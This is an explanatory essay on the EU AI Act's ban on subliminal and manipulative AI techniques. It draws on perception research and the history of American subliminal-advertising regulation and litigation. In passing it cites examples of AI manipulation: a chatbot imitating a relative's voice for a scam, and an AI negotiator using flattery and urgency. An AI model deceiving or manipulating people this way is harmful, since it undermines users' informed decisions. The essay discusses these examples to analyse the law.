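# Legal bans on subliminal and manipulative AI, read through the law of subliminal advertising

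## Subliminal influence and the EU ban on manipulative AI: the basic terms

A subliminal stimulus is a sight, sound or touch that affects a person who does not notice perceiving it. Broadcasters and governments began to ban such stimuli in the late 1950s, after James Vicary, an American market researcher, falsely claimed to have raised a cinema's sales with messages too brief to see. The people who wrote those rules were thinking of briefly flashed images and whispered sounds. The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, uses the same word in prohibiting certain AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness".

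Much of the AI that might influence people today does so through language. A chatbot's user can read every word of a reply, scroll back to it and show it to a friend, so anything hidden in the exchange is something other than the message. It is therefore unclear how much the EU ban has in common with the older law on subliminal advertising beyond the word "subliminal".

### The text of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is about AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Further conditions follow in the same long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding document usually called the Guidelines, divides the sentence into four conditions. The ban applies only where a practice meets all of them:

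1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort how a person or group behaves, or are meant to. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
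4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to the person concerned, to another person or to a group.

The Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion, and from the distortion to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, counts this link as a fifth condition.

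The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The AI Act does not define "subliminal", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the word authoritatively. Psychologists have been trying to define it since long before the Act.

### Two thresholds

Suppose a screen shows a word for 16 milliseconds, about one refresh of an ordinary monitor, and then covers it with a pattern. The viewers say they saw nothing. The experimenter then shows them two words, and they must pick the one that was on the screen, even if they have to guess. They pick correctly 60% of the time, though they would be right only half the time if the word had not affected them.

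The example involves two thresholds. The subjective threshold is the intensity above which a person reports having perceived a stimulus, where intensity can mean brightness, loudness or duration. The objective threshold is the intensity below which a stimulus has no measurable effect on a person's responses, even on forced guesses. The 16-millisecond word is below the subjective threshold, since the viewers report nothing, and above the objective one, since their guesses beat chance. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) defines a subliminal stimulus as one between these two thresholds. If the word left the guesses at 50%, the attempt at subliminal influence would have failed, at least by that test.

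The 60% is meaningful only over many trials. A person who guesses blindly between two words will get at least six out of ten right more than a third of the time, but at least 120 out of 200 right only about three times in a thousand. A demonstration with a handful of viewers therefore proves very little either way.

Results like these are nearly as old as experimental psychology. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) recount in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* that Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves in the 1880s with slightly different pressures on a finger. Even when they felt no difference, they picked the stronger pressure well over half the time. Boris Sidis later showed people cards with letters and digits from so far away that they reported seeing only a blurred spot, but they could still tell a letter from a digit better than chance. Other researchers got similar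 results with whispered letter names.

A modern version shows how much depends on the details. Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, showed 43 people a face or a house for 16.7 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after it. On every trial the participants said which of the two it was and whether it had been visible, with instructions to answer "visible" if they had even a vague idea of the category. On the trials that they called invisible, their average sensitivity was 1.20 on a scale where zero is pure guessing. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that would be about 73% correct. When the experimenters turned the masking pattern up to full contrast, sensitivity fell to 0.02, which is to say that people were guessing. The pictures had been on the screen for exactly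 as long as before. A rule that described subliminal images by their duration alone would therefore be a crude one, because what surrounds an image matters too. (Brain scans could still tell faces from houses at full masking, so the objective threshold is a limit on measurable responses, and some processing may go on below it.)

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between the thresholds means that viewers perceive something without being conscious of it, or that they consciously see a little but are too cautious to say so. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 32 researchers who tried to agree on methods for the field, point out in *Studying unconscious processing* (2025) that two people with the same faint experience may report it differently, one as "seen" and the other as "not seen". They conclude that there is currently no definitive way to decide between the two readings when reports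 and forced guesses conflict. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, in *New methods, old questions* (2025), describe experiments in which the thresholds converge. They also describe sceptics who think it sensible to assume that all perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. A court that called experts on the 60% viewers could expect to hear both accounts.

### Why no stimulus is subliminal for everyone

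People differ in how sharp their senses are, so some notice a stimulus that others miss. In a study of masked shapes, *Perceptual Discrimination of Basic Object Features Is Not Facilitated When Priming Stimuli*, thresholds ranged from 5% to 40% luminance contrast, with a mean of about 20%. That is an eightfold range among people using the same laboratory equipment and doing the same task.

Thresholds also vary within one person. Bermúdez and colleagues note that people perceive less acutely when they are tired or their attention is divided. The task matters too. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, a review of work on masked words, reports higher thresholds when people had to say whether the letters were upper or lower case than when they only had to detect a word. Fatigue can also distort the measurement. Stockart and colleagues warn that bored participants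 tested at the end of a long session may do badly and appear to have seen less than they did.

Strictly speaking, then, a stimulus is subliminal only for a certain person at a certain moment. Even in experiments with stimuli that nobody is supposed to see, people consciously see them on some trials. This must be even more true of a mass audience. If 99% of a million viewers miss a message, 10,000 notice it, which is presumably how some hidden messages are discovered.

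A law could use the average viewer's threshold of perception or that of the most sensitive viewer. It could also avoid this choice by describing how someone made the message, or what they meant it to do, instead of whether the audience can perceive it.

### Four things a person may be unaware of

So far, this section has discussed stimuli that people don't perceive. People who clearly perceive a stimulus can still be unaware of other things, which probably matter more for AI. Four of these are worth distinguishing.

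- *The stimulus.* In an experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues describe, a car passed information about energy use to its driver through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The data suggested more economical driving, including among drivers who reported no awareness of the vibrations.
- *Who is behind it.* Here the person perceives the message but mistakes its source, or does not realise that anyone is trying to influence them. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative in order to run a scam.
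- *How it works.* Uber has used messages that told drivers how far they were from some arbitrary sum, such as six dollars short of $40, to discourage them from ending a shift. A driver could read the message and guess why Uber had sent it. The driver was less likely to know that people work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, and that the message made logging off look like a loss.
- *What it does to them.* Pratte and Rouder (2009) discuss an experiment in which people who had read words related to old age then left the laboratory more slowly than others did. They had seen the words, and could have taken account of them had they known of the influence. (Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the result, but the distinction does not depend on it.)

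One technique can involve several of these at once. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment on search engines in which changing the order of the same 30 results could shift voting preferences by more than 20%, while a large proportion of participants remained unaware of the intervention. Those participants could read every result but did not know that somebody had arranged the order to influence them, so it is hard to see how they could have known how the arrangement worked or allowed for its effect.

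The laboratory tests for thresholds measure only whether people are unaware of the stimulus. Stockart and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition of unconscious processing the cases where people perceive something but miss its effect on them. This matters a good deal for conversational AI, meaning chatbots, companions, writing assistants and other systems that influence people through dialogue or suggested text. A user who was shown the transcript and asked whether they had seen the words would say yes, and that answer would complete the test. An investigator would have to ask separately whether the user knew who was behind the words. Finding out what the words did would usually require comparing users who read them with similar people who did not, since people can hardly report an effect they have not noticed.

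The narrow definition counts a technique as subliminal only if the person is unaware of the stimulus itself. Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broad definition, under which a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to be unaware of the influence attempt, how it works, or its effects on them. Some lawyers already use the word this broadly. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, counts deepfakes, messages aimed at a person's psychological profile, and bots that amplify a story as subliminal methods, although all of them present people with something they can see or hear. The Guidelines also tend toward the broad definition.

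Few people who watch an advertisement could explain how it works on them, so a law that banned every subliminal technique in the broad sense would threaten a great deal of ordinary persuasion. Anyone who defines the technique broadly therefore has a reason to add other conditions before the ban applies.

### Conduct bans and effect bans

Any rule against hidden influence, whether it covers television advertisements or chatbots, raises three questions: how its drafters defined hidden influence, how anyone could prove a breach, and who enforces the rule. How anyone could prove a breach depends mainly on whether the rule is a conduct ban or an effect ban.

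A conduct ban prohibits using a technique, whether or not it works or harms anyone. An effect ban is narrower. It prohibits the technique only if it changes behaviour or is likely to, and usually requires harm as well. EU media law contains a conduct ban on subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, while Article 5(1)(a) is an effect ban. The European Commission gives briefly flashed images and masked sounds as examples of subliminal techniques, but adds that they are not necessarily prohibited unless the other conditions are met. An advertiser who put a hidden image in a commercial could therefore break media law even if the image influenced no one, but an AI system that inserted the same image would not breach Article 5(1)(a) by that alone.

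A recording may be most of the evidence a regulator needs to enforce a conduct ban. Someone still has to decide whether the image counts as subliminal, which raises the problem of thresholds, but its effect on the audience doesn't have to be shown. An effect ban requires comparing the person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. Enforcement also differs in practice because everyone who watches a broadcast sees the same pictures and a regulator can ask for the tape, whereas a chatbot's replies vary from one user to the next and the company usually holds the logs.

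The effects of subliminal stimuli in the narrow sense are especially hard to prove because they are so small. Bermúdez and colleagues summarise research in which such stimuli tend to leave no trace beyond about a tenth of a second, and seem to trigger an action only in people who already intend it. The guesses of the 60% viewers show that some information about a word got through, which is enough to clear the objective threshold. But this falls far short of material distortion, where a person's ability to make an informed decision is appreciably impaired and they decide differently as a result.

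The flashed word is the clearest example of a subliminal technique, but it would probably not meet the EU ban's conditions on distortion and harm. A chatbot that persuades someone over several weeks to hand over their savings could meet those conditions quite easily, but there would be a dispute about whether anything it did was subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

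## The 1957 cinema hoax and American broadcasting policy

In the summer of 1957, James Vicary claimed to have run a "scientific test" at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said that he had flashed two hidden messages, "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn", for 1/3000 of a second each during the film *Picnic*, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Appel's article for the American advertising agencies' trade association, describes Vicary as an unsuccessful market researcher who earned a lot of consulting income from the publicity.

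Even genuine figures of this kind would have shown very little, because popcorn sales also depend on the weather, the size of the audience and the film, and *Picnic* may itself have made people hungry. TIME magazine reported that the messages ran for six weeks, which would have been long enough for Vicary to show them on only some days and compare the sales per ticket. A television station in Bangor, Maine, did something similar at about the same time, flashing a request for letters every eleven seconds on alternate days.

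Vicary never released a detailed description of his test. Appel writes that Vicary, under pressure to document his method and repeat the result, changed his story several times and eventually admitted that he had made up the results. *The Roots of Subliminal Perception*, a page on a University of Michigan website, dates the admission to 1962. Some critics doubt that he ran any test at all.

### Washington and the broadcasters react

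By November 1957 about 20 members of Congress had sent worried inquiries to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), the FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, replied that the FCC was investigating but that he was not sure it had complete jurisdiction. The law forbade the FCC to censor broadcasts, he said, but it could review a station's overall programming when the station applied to renew its licence, including the types of advertising and how the station presented them.

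The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, was also receiving letters. Its officials wanted to know whether the method itself might count as improper advertising, and whether any advertiser was using it to disparage competitors or make false claims. "Eat Popcorn" neither disparaged a competitor nor made a false claim, so anyone who wanted to ban Vicary's messages would have had to object to their being hidden.

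Some FCC engineers questioned whether the technique could work on television. They estimated that the shortest image a station could transmit lasted about a thirtieth of a second, a hundred times as long as Vicary's flash. They expected viewers to notice that something was there, even if they couldn't read it. Vicary replied that his company had found a way around this limit but declined to describe it.

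Broadcasters took a position sooner. TIME reported that all three national networks denied having used the technique, though some of their executives "seemed curious and interested". The television industry's code board questioned it within weeks. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that two radio stations were already trying sound versions. WCCO in Minneapolis used its "Phantom Spots" to promote programmes and public service projects, while KLTI in Longview, Texas, was selling airtime for its "Radio Active Iso-Spots".

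On 13 January 1958 Vicary's company, Subliminal Projection, demonstrated its technique to members of Congress, the FCC and the press by flashing "Eat Popcorn" every five seconds during a television programme. The trade paper *Printer's Ink* observed that the guests had gone to see something that is not supposed to be seen, had not seen it, and seemed satisfied. One senator joked about wanting a hot dog. Viewers would have seen the same thing whether the hidden message was powerful, useless or missing. The company's representatives also assured their guests that the technique "would not make a Republican switch to a Democrat" but could raise turnout. They had no evidence for this. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a 1980s note in a New York University law journal, points out that turnout often decides elections, which made the assurance less comforting.

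Broadcasters' own experiments were more informative, though only about perception. The BBC transmitted a supposedly subliminal four-word news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived the item but only 20 got it right, so a few viewers could read a message meant to be invisible. A Los Angeles station flashed "Drive safely" during the news, apparently without reducing accidents.

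In 1962 an announcer on the CBS programme *To Tell the Truth* told the national audience that the credits contained subliminal messages. Viewers and the FCC complained, and the network then explained that the announcement was a hoax.

### What hidden images have been shown to do

There is decent evidence that a word people can't consciously identify may still affect how they process the next one. In the 1970s the British psychologist Anthony Marcel used a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a real word. They recognise "lawyer" faster after seeing "judge" than after seeing "juice". *The Roots of Subliminal Perception* describes how Marcel found this kind of priming even when observers found it difficult or impossible to tell whether a first word had appeared at all. But the effect is on the speed of a small judgement the person is already trying to make, which is very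 different from getting a cinema audience to buy popcorn.

Much bolder claims were circulating by the early 1980s. *First Amendment Dialogue* reports an experiment in which the hidden message "Mommy and I are one" reduced nervous snacking more than "People are walking" did. The note accepts that such messages can change behaviour and moves directly to how the law should control them.

The evidence that subliminal advertising affects what people buy is weak. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?*, a 2026 post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, cites an older meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). The meta-analysis put the effect of subliminal advertising on consumer choice at a correlation of 0.059, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. If half of all participants choose the advertised brand, that correlation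 means about 53 in 100 choose it after the hidden message and about 47 in 100 without it. An experimenter would need roughly 2,250 people, half of them shown the message, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A pooled figure so close to zero could easily reflect the habit of publishing positive results and leaving the others unpublished.

Some later experiments found effects on choice, but only under restrictive conditions, and Replication Index considers even these results fragile. Vicary had said in 1957 that his messages could reach only viewers who were psychologically receptive. Bermúdez and colleagues summarise research with a similar finding, in which subliminal stimuli seem to trigger an action only in people who already intend it.

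Replication Index also criticises the literature on unconscious priming more generally. Its main example is a 1996 experiment in which Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words related to old age. Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with a larger sample and automated measurement, and their first experiment did not reproduce the effect. Participants in the original study could see the words, so the failure is only indirect evidence about flashed images. It does undermine the broader idea that stray cues can steer people without their knowledge. The post responded to an article that had cited Bargh's work as grounds for concern about AI negotiation agents. Replication Index argues that an AI negotiator would be more effective using flattery, urgency and well-chosen framing, all of which the other party can see.

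If this reading of the evidence is right, a regulator could almost never prove that a hidden image changed what viewers bought, and the FCC never tried to.

### The Husker Du commercial and the 1974 notice

The date of the FCC's policy is somewhat unclear. TIME later wrote that subliminal techniques had been against FCC policy since 1957, but in November of that year Doerfer was still unsure whether the FCC could act. The FCC made its position explicit in January 1974, after a dispute over a memory game called Husker Du.

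A 60-second commercial for the game Husker Du began running on local stations in late November 1973. The Analog Age's *The Husker Du Subliminal Scandal* (2023), which draws on a New York Times report from that December, reports that someone had spliced in a single frame reading "Get It" at four points. At the usual 24 frames a second, that is four of 1,440 frames. Viewers noticed anyway and complained. The distributor, the Premium Corporation of America, blamed "an exuberant young man" at the production firm in Minneapolis. Sam McLeod, who had reviewed the commercial for the distributor, claimed to have missed the frames: "Unless you know it's there, you don't catch it."

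The code authority of the National Association of Broadcasters alerted stations that the commercial violated the industry's own code, and most of them cut the frames out. Robert Choate, a consumer advocate, claimed to have seen the unedited version on WPIX in New York on 19 December, and complained to the FCC and the FTC that it was still running there and in Chicago, Detroit and Tucson. The code was voluntary, and the code authority had no power over the New York and Tucson stations, which did not belong to it but did hold FCC licences.

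In its public notice of 24 January 1974, the FCC stated that using "subliminal perception" was inconsistent with a licensee's obligations and that broadcasts using such techniques were contrary to the public interest. It explained: "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

The most natural reading is that the deception lies in concealing the message, since "Get It" is a suggestion and a suggestion can't be false. Someone who hides a message in a commercial wants it to work on viewers who don't know it is there and therefore can't discount it. Those viewers wrongly believe they are watching only the visible advertisement. On this reading, a failed attempt is still an attempt to deceive, which is why the FCC could set aside the question of whether subliminal advertising works.

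The word "clearly" is too strong for some cases, though. Warner Brothers has acknowledged using a subliminal death mask in a dream sequence in *The Exorcist*, presumably to frighten viewers who had chosen to see a horror film. A station that broadcast the film would be transmitting a hidden image, but it's hard to say whom it would be deceiving. An editor might also leave a stray frame in by accident. The FCC's reasoning fits an advertiser who hides a sales message, but it is weaker for cases less like that one.

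### A conduct ban in two lines

The policy is a conduct ban because a licensee can act contrary to it just by broadcasting the technique. The FCC doesn't need to show that anyone bought the game or was harmed by buying it.

The FCC's definition also avoids much of the difficulty with thresholds. *The FCC's viewpoint on "subliminal techniques" in radio and TV*, another University of Michigan page, reproduces a passage from the agency's manual for broadcasters, which describes subliminal programming as "designed to be perceived on a subconscious level only". The definition is narrow, but it depends on the message's design, not on what a given viewer sees. The makers of the Husker Du commercial therefore couldn't have defended themselves by pointing out that people had noticed the frames. The disadvantage is that somebody may have to find out what the designer intended.

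The policy has very little legal content. The FCC's *Subliminal perception* (1979), the entry at 47 CFR 73.4250 in the Code of Federal Regulations, consists of two cross-references, one to the 1974 notice and one to an information bulletin from 1977. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* had the same text in January 2025. The entry contains no maximum duration for an image, no test of visibility, no procedure and no penalty. The Michigan page says that the FCC will revoke a broadcaster's licence if someone proves that it used subliminal messages, but the entry does not commit the FCC to this.

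The FCC had announced how it understood licensees' existing duty to serve the public interest. To punish a station, it would have had to apply that general duty to the facts of the case. News reports tend to call the policy a ban, while the same Michigan page describes it as something less than a regulation against subliminal advertising. Both descriptions are fair, and the difference probably mattered little to station managers who had licences to renew.

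### The Wichita exception

In 1978 the FCC allowed a television station to broadcast a subliminal message, a practice the notice had condemned. The police were looking for a murderer, and the message urged the killer to "contact the chief". TIME described this as an "emergency exception" and, citing reports, identified the station as KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas. According to *First Amendment Dialogue*, the message didn't work.

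The FCC evidently thought that its policy covered a public service message from the police as well as advertising, or the station would not have needed an exception. The agency could also grant one quickly, which is easier with a policy statement than with an act of Congress. But the exception is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of the notice. The message to the killer was as concealed as "Get It", and the station transmitted it to everyone watching in order to reach one person. If the objection to hidden messages is that they are deceptive, then the FCC decided that the search for a murderer justified the deception. That view is defensible, but it requires weighing the purpose of the message, which the notice does not allow.

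The exception is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "whether effective or not", because nobody would ask for permission, or grant it, without some hope that the message might work. At least twelve years after Vicary's confession discredited the original evidence, police, broadcasters and regulators were apparently still willing to try the technique.

### The "RATS" advertisement

The best-known case came during the 2000 presidential election, when the Republican National Committee attacked Al Gore's prescription drug plan in a television advertisement. As the narrator said that under the plan "bureaucrats decide", the word "RATS" flashed on the screen, too briefly for most people to notice. Slowing the tape down made the word obvious. The advertisement had by then run for about two weeks, more than 4,000 times in 33 markets, at a reported cost of over $2.5 million.

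Alex Castellanos, who made the advertisement, denied intending to make it subliminal and called it a coincidence that the letters which appeared first spelled that word. Republicans also said the flash was meant to make the advertisement more visually interesting. The two explanations are compatible, since the flash could have been deliberate and the word an accident. George W. Bush, the party's candidate, offered a different defence, quoted in CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC*: "One frame out of 900 hardly in my judgment makes a conspiracy." But a subliminal image has to be a tiny fraction of what surrounds it. In the Husker Du commercial the proportion was one frame in 360, and the FCC had not treated that as an excuse.

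Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, asked the FCC for a review on 13 September 2000. Two days later the agency wrote to 217 television stations that might have carried the advertisement. According to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*, the FCC asked whether each station had run the advertisement, when and how often, and whether anyone there had known about the word. It asked stations that had known to explain "the facts and circumstances" of their decision to broadcast it. The letter included the sentence about deception from the 1974 notice and a reminder that the FCC had not yet decided anything.

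None of the FCC's questions was about whether the word had changed voters' opinions of Gore, and its policy gave it no reason to ask. An effect ban would have required an estimate of how people who saw the advertisement would have voted without that one frame, during a campaign full of other advertisements. The correlation of 0.059 suggests that any effect would have been hard to detect.

On 9 March 2001, almost six months after the senators' complaint and with Bush now president, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent a letter dismissing their request for an investigation. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (2001) lists the letter among that week's decisions. Commissioner Gloria Tristani issued a press statement about the dismissal.

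### Technique, knowledge and the power of the licence

The RATS case shows that proof is still difficult when effect and harm are set aside. The first difficulty is proving the technique itself. Everyone could agree that the word was on the tape, because a single frame is easy to find by slow playback. But whether it was "designed" to escape notice depended on what Castellanos intended, and he had denied any such intent.

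Other methods leave less obvious traces. In 1958 two Indiana University faculty members used a faint beam of light to superimpose the words "Watch Frank Edwards" on a Bloomington station's nightly film without interrupting the picture. According to a report prepared for Senator Wendell Anderson and quoted in *First Amendment Dialogue*, slow playback would expose quick cuts, but nobody could isolate low-contrast images. That judgement concerned the equipment of the 1970s, but it still shows that a recording is good evidence only if the investigator knows what to look for.

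The other difficulty was whether the station knew about the message. The sentences quoted above from the 1974 notice don't mention knowledge, but Appel describes the policy as one against knowingly airing subliminal advertising, and the FCC asked about knowledge directly in its letters of 2000. It would be harsh to threaten a station's licence over a word that its staff had never seen. McLeod's excuse for the Husker Du commercial would be even more believable from a station, because stations receive finished advertisements from other people and have less reason to examine them frame by frame. The excuse also becomes more believable the better the message is hidden.

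So the FCC could question the stations, which might well have known nothing, but it had no power over the campaign that had commissioned the advertisement. The same was true in 1973, when the man who spliced in the frames worked for a production firm and the complaint to the FCC was about the stations that kept showing them. In both cases, anyone who may have intended to deceive was outside the FCC's authority.

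Despite this, the FCC's power over licences probably had a considerable effect. A station depends on its licence, so the FCC could get the attention of 217 stations with one letter, sent two days after a complaint, without first proving anything. A station that learns of a hidden frame has every reason to remove it, and can do so at almost no cost. The power over licences would therefore be better at discouraging repeated use of a message after its discovery than at preventing the first broadcast.

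Outside broadcasting, often nobody had comparable power. Wilson Bryan Key, whose 1973 book *Subliminal Seduction* persuaded many Americans that advertisers hid the word "sex" in ice cubes, reported that a congressional candidate in Virginia had complained about hidden letters in campaign literature. The state's election commission refused to accept the complaint, which may have had little basis, since Key saw hidden letters in a great many places. Alcohol is an exception. *The Roots of Subliminal Perception* mentions federal regulations against subliminal messages in advertisements for malt beverages and distilled spirits. Those regulations apply to the drinks companies themselves, whether or not the station carrying the advertisement knows about the message.

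## The Judas Priest and Ozzy Osbourne lawsuits

Record companies don't need broadcasting licences, so the FCC had no power over what they put on an album. A family that blamed a hidden message for a death had to sue and prove that the message had worked, which the FCC did not need to show. After their sons' suicides, parents in Nevada sued the British heavy metal band Judas Priest, and parents in Georgia sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne. The parents lost both cases, though for rather different reasons.

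### Two words on a 1978 album

On 23 December 1985 Raymond Belknap, 18, and James Vance, 20, shot themselves in a churchyard in Sparks, Nevada. They had been drinking beer, smoking marijuana and, according to Fitzer's *Do Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest Contribute to the Market Place*, listening to the Judas Priest album *Stained Class*. Belknap died at once. Vance survived with severe facial injuries and died in 1988. The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020) reports that he had undergone three years of reconstructive surgery costing $400,000.

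The parents sued the band and CBS Records, alleging that one song, "Better by You, Better than Me", concealed the words "Do it" seven times. Silverglate (1990), in *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment*, reprints the lyrics with the alleged commands marked, three in one chorus and four in the next. The parents also claimed that parts of the album, when played backwards, contained sinister phrases such as "sing my evil spirit", and that the subconscious could decipher them.

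The plaintiffs targeted the alleged subliminal words "Do it", rather than the song's audible line "Tell her the world's not much for living for", because the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects lyrics that people can hear. In October 1988 the judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, gave CBS 30 days to hand over the master tape, which the company said it couldn't find. Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1988) reported that he warned there would be no trial without evidence of subliminal messages.

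The parents therefore had to rely on a phrase whose meaning depends on what "it" refers to. As Timothy Moore, a psychologist who testified for the band, explained in a 1996 article in Skeptical Inquirer, they could not use anything audible on the record to supply that meaning, because audible material was protected. So they had to accept that the two men were already suicidal and argue that the hidden words triggered that inclination.

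### The 1989 ruling on free speech

The band denied hiding anything, and also argued that subliminal lyrics are speech with the same protection as other lyrics. Whitehead rejected this argument in 1989, before the trial. He considered three common justifications for free speech: truth prevails when ideas compete, self-government requires debate, and people develop by expressing themselves. He thought all three assumed some discussion between speaker and audience. Hidden messages "do not convey ideas or information to be processed by the listener", he wrote, and a listener who doesn't know a message is there can't judge or answer it. He added that people have a right to be free from unwanted speech and can't avoid speech they don't notice.

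Moore comments that this ruling makes sense only if subliminal messages have the power that the parents attributed to them. That seems partly right, because the worry about manipulation depends on the messages having an effect. But a message that nobody can notice contributes nothing to debate, whether or not it works.

### The experts

Wilson Bryan Key, who had popularised the idea of hidden words in ice cubes, gave extensive evidence for the parents before the trial but had little influence on the trial itself. He may have damaged his credibility by claiming to find subliminal messages on Ritz crackers and in the Sistine Chapel.

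Howard Shevrin, who had researched subliminal influence for over twenty years, was a much more serious witness. He theorized that people can decide to ignore a command they hear, but if they take it in without noticing, they don't know that it came from outside. It may then feel like their own impulse and add to any inclination they already have. In someone close to suicide, this might be enough to lead to an attempt.

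The theory is ingenious, and Whitehead considered Shevrin one of the parents' two most credible witnesses. But when Bill Peterson, a defence lawyer, asked which experiments supported it, Shevrin referred to "hundreds". Pressed to name one, he eventually mentioned three or four, and according to Moore none of them came close to showing that hidden commands influence motives. Moore was a witness for the other side, so his description of those studies is hardly neutral, but his logical objection holds without it. Shevrin assumed that a command has some influence on anyone who registers it, yet people routinely ignore commands.

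The defence called three psychologists. Moore criticised the methods of experiments with inaudible sounds. Don Read described research on how people understand and remember reversed speech, and Anthony Pratkanis described an experiment in which subliminal self-help tapes had not worked.

### What the judge found

Whitehead ruled for the band on 24 August 1990. Lawyers quoted by Mike Henderson in the Reno Gazette-Journal said the trial had cost well over $600,000. Moore breaks the parents' case into four propositions: the recording contained an inaudible message, somebody had put it there deliberately, it was subliminal, and it contributed to the suicides. The parents proved that the message existed and was subliminal, but not that it was deliberate or that it contributed to the suicides.

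Whitehead accepted that the "Do it" sounds were on the record. He called them subliminal because people could make them out only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them. Moore objects that this confuses a sound that listeners don't consciously notice with one that affects them anyway. In the terms used for the flashed word, Whitehead had evidence that the sounds were below the subjective threshold, but neither side had shown that they were above the objective one. Researchers could have tested this by playing listeners the passage with and without the sounds and making them guess which version they had heard.

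Whitehead decided that the sounds were accidental, produced when a guitar chord coincided with the singer breathing out. The supposed words weren't on any single track of the 24-track tape, as they presumably would have been if someone had recorded a voice saying them. Moore also points out that anyone who isolates and amplifies dozens of snippets of a rock song will probably find a few intelligible phrases, because people tend to hear what they are listening for.

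On causation, Whitehead found that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude". The strongest evidence had shown only "anxiety, distress or tension". A University of Washington announcement, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), also reported that a subliminal word's influence lasts only about a tenth of a second. This limit further supports his finding, because walking to a churchyard takes longer than that.

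Whitehead also named other explanations for what the two men did. Both had histories of drug abuse, failure at school and unemployment, and both came from violent homes. Belknap had attempted suicide before. The parents had to concede some of this history to give the "it" in "Do it" a meaning, but the same facts meant that the hidden words were not needed to explain the men's actions.

### The witness who remembers the message

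Other testimony shows how hard these claims are to prove. A guidance counsellor at Vance's school testified that in the spring of 1986 Vance had told her, "We got a message. It told us just Do It." Whitehead thought this supported the view that both men had perceived the words subliminally. But Shevrin's theory depended on Vance being unaware of the message, and the remark suggests that he was aware of it. Shevrin saw the problem and suggested that press reports might have influenced the counsellor or that she was misremembering.

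So a plaintiff can't testify that the message was there without having noticed it, and remembering it is evidence that it wasn't subliminal. At most, an honest witness could say that, looking back, they believe something influenced them.

*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1991) provides good evidence on how reliable such a belief is. The researchers recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem, and gave them commercial tapes whose makers claimed that inaudible messages would help. They varied the labels independently of the contents, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. The participants used the tapes for a month, as the manufacturers recommended.

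Neither kind of tape produced its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem scores rose somewhat in all groups, which the researchers attributed to a general placebo effect. More than a third of participants also had the illusion of a specific improvement in whatever the label promised. For example, someone given a self-esteem tape labelled as a memory tape might sincerely report a better memory.

Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says* quotes a seller of subliminal tapes who answered critics by citing "lots of customers who write us testimonials". The experiment shows why a company could receive many sincere letters about a tape that does nothing. Court testimony can be sincere but mistaken in the same way, so Vance could have believed everything he told the counsellor and still have been wrong about the record.

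The tape experiment shows that people can feel influenced by something that had no influence on them, because they expected it to. The tapes had no specific effect, so any specific improvement that people reported had to be an illusion. People may well recognise a real influence, but they can also miss one, as did the participants in the search engine experiment who didn't realise that anyone had arranged their results. A person's testimony that they were or weren't influenced therefore can't replace a comparison with people who were not exposed.

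### Osbourne and the meaning of "subliminal"

Michael Waller, a teenager whose parents called him "troubled", died by suicide in May 1986. In their first complaint, his parents alleged that he had repeatedly listened to Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", and that a 28-second interlude contained audible lyrics telling him to shoot himself. They later amended the complaint to allege that the same lyrics were a subliminal message, which listeners could understand only if the music was adjusted electronically.

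The new version was legally attractive because audible lyrics are protected. In 1988 a California appeal court had refused to hold Osbourne liable for another young man's suicide in *McCollum v. CBS*, a case about the same song. According to Silverglate, that court found that a listener who concentrated could understand the words in the interlude.

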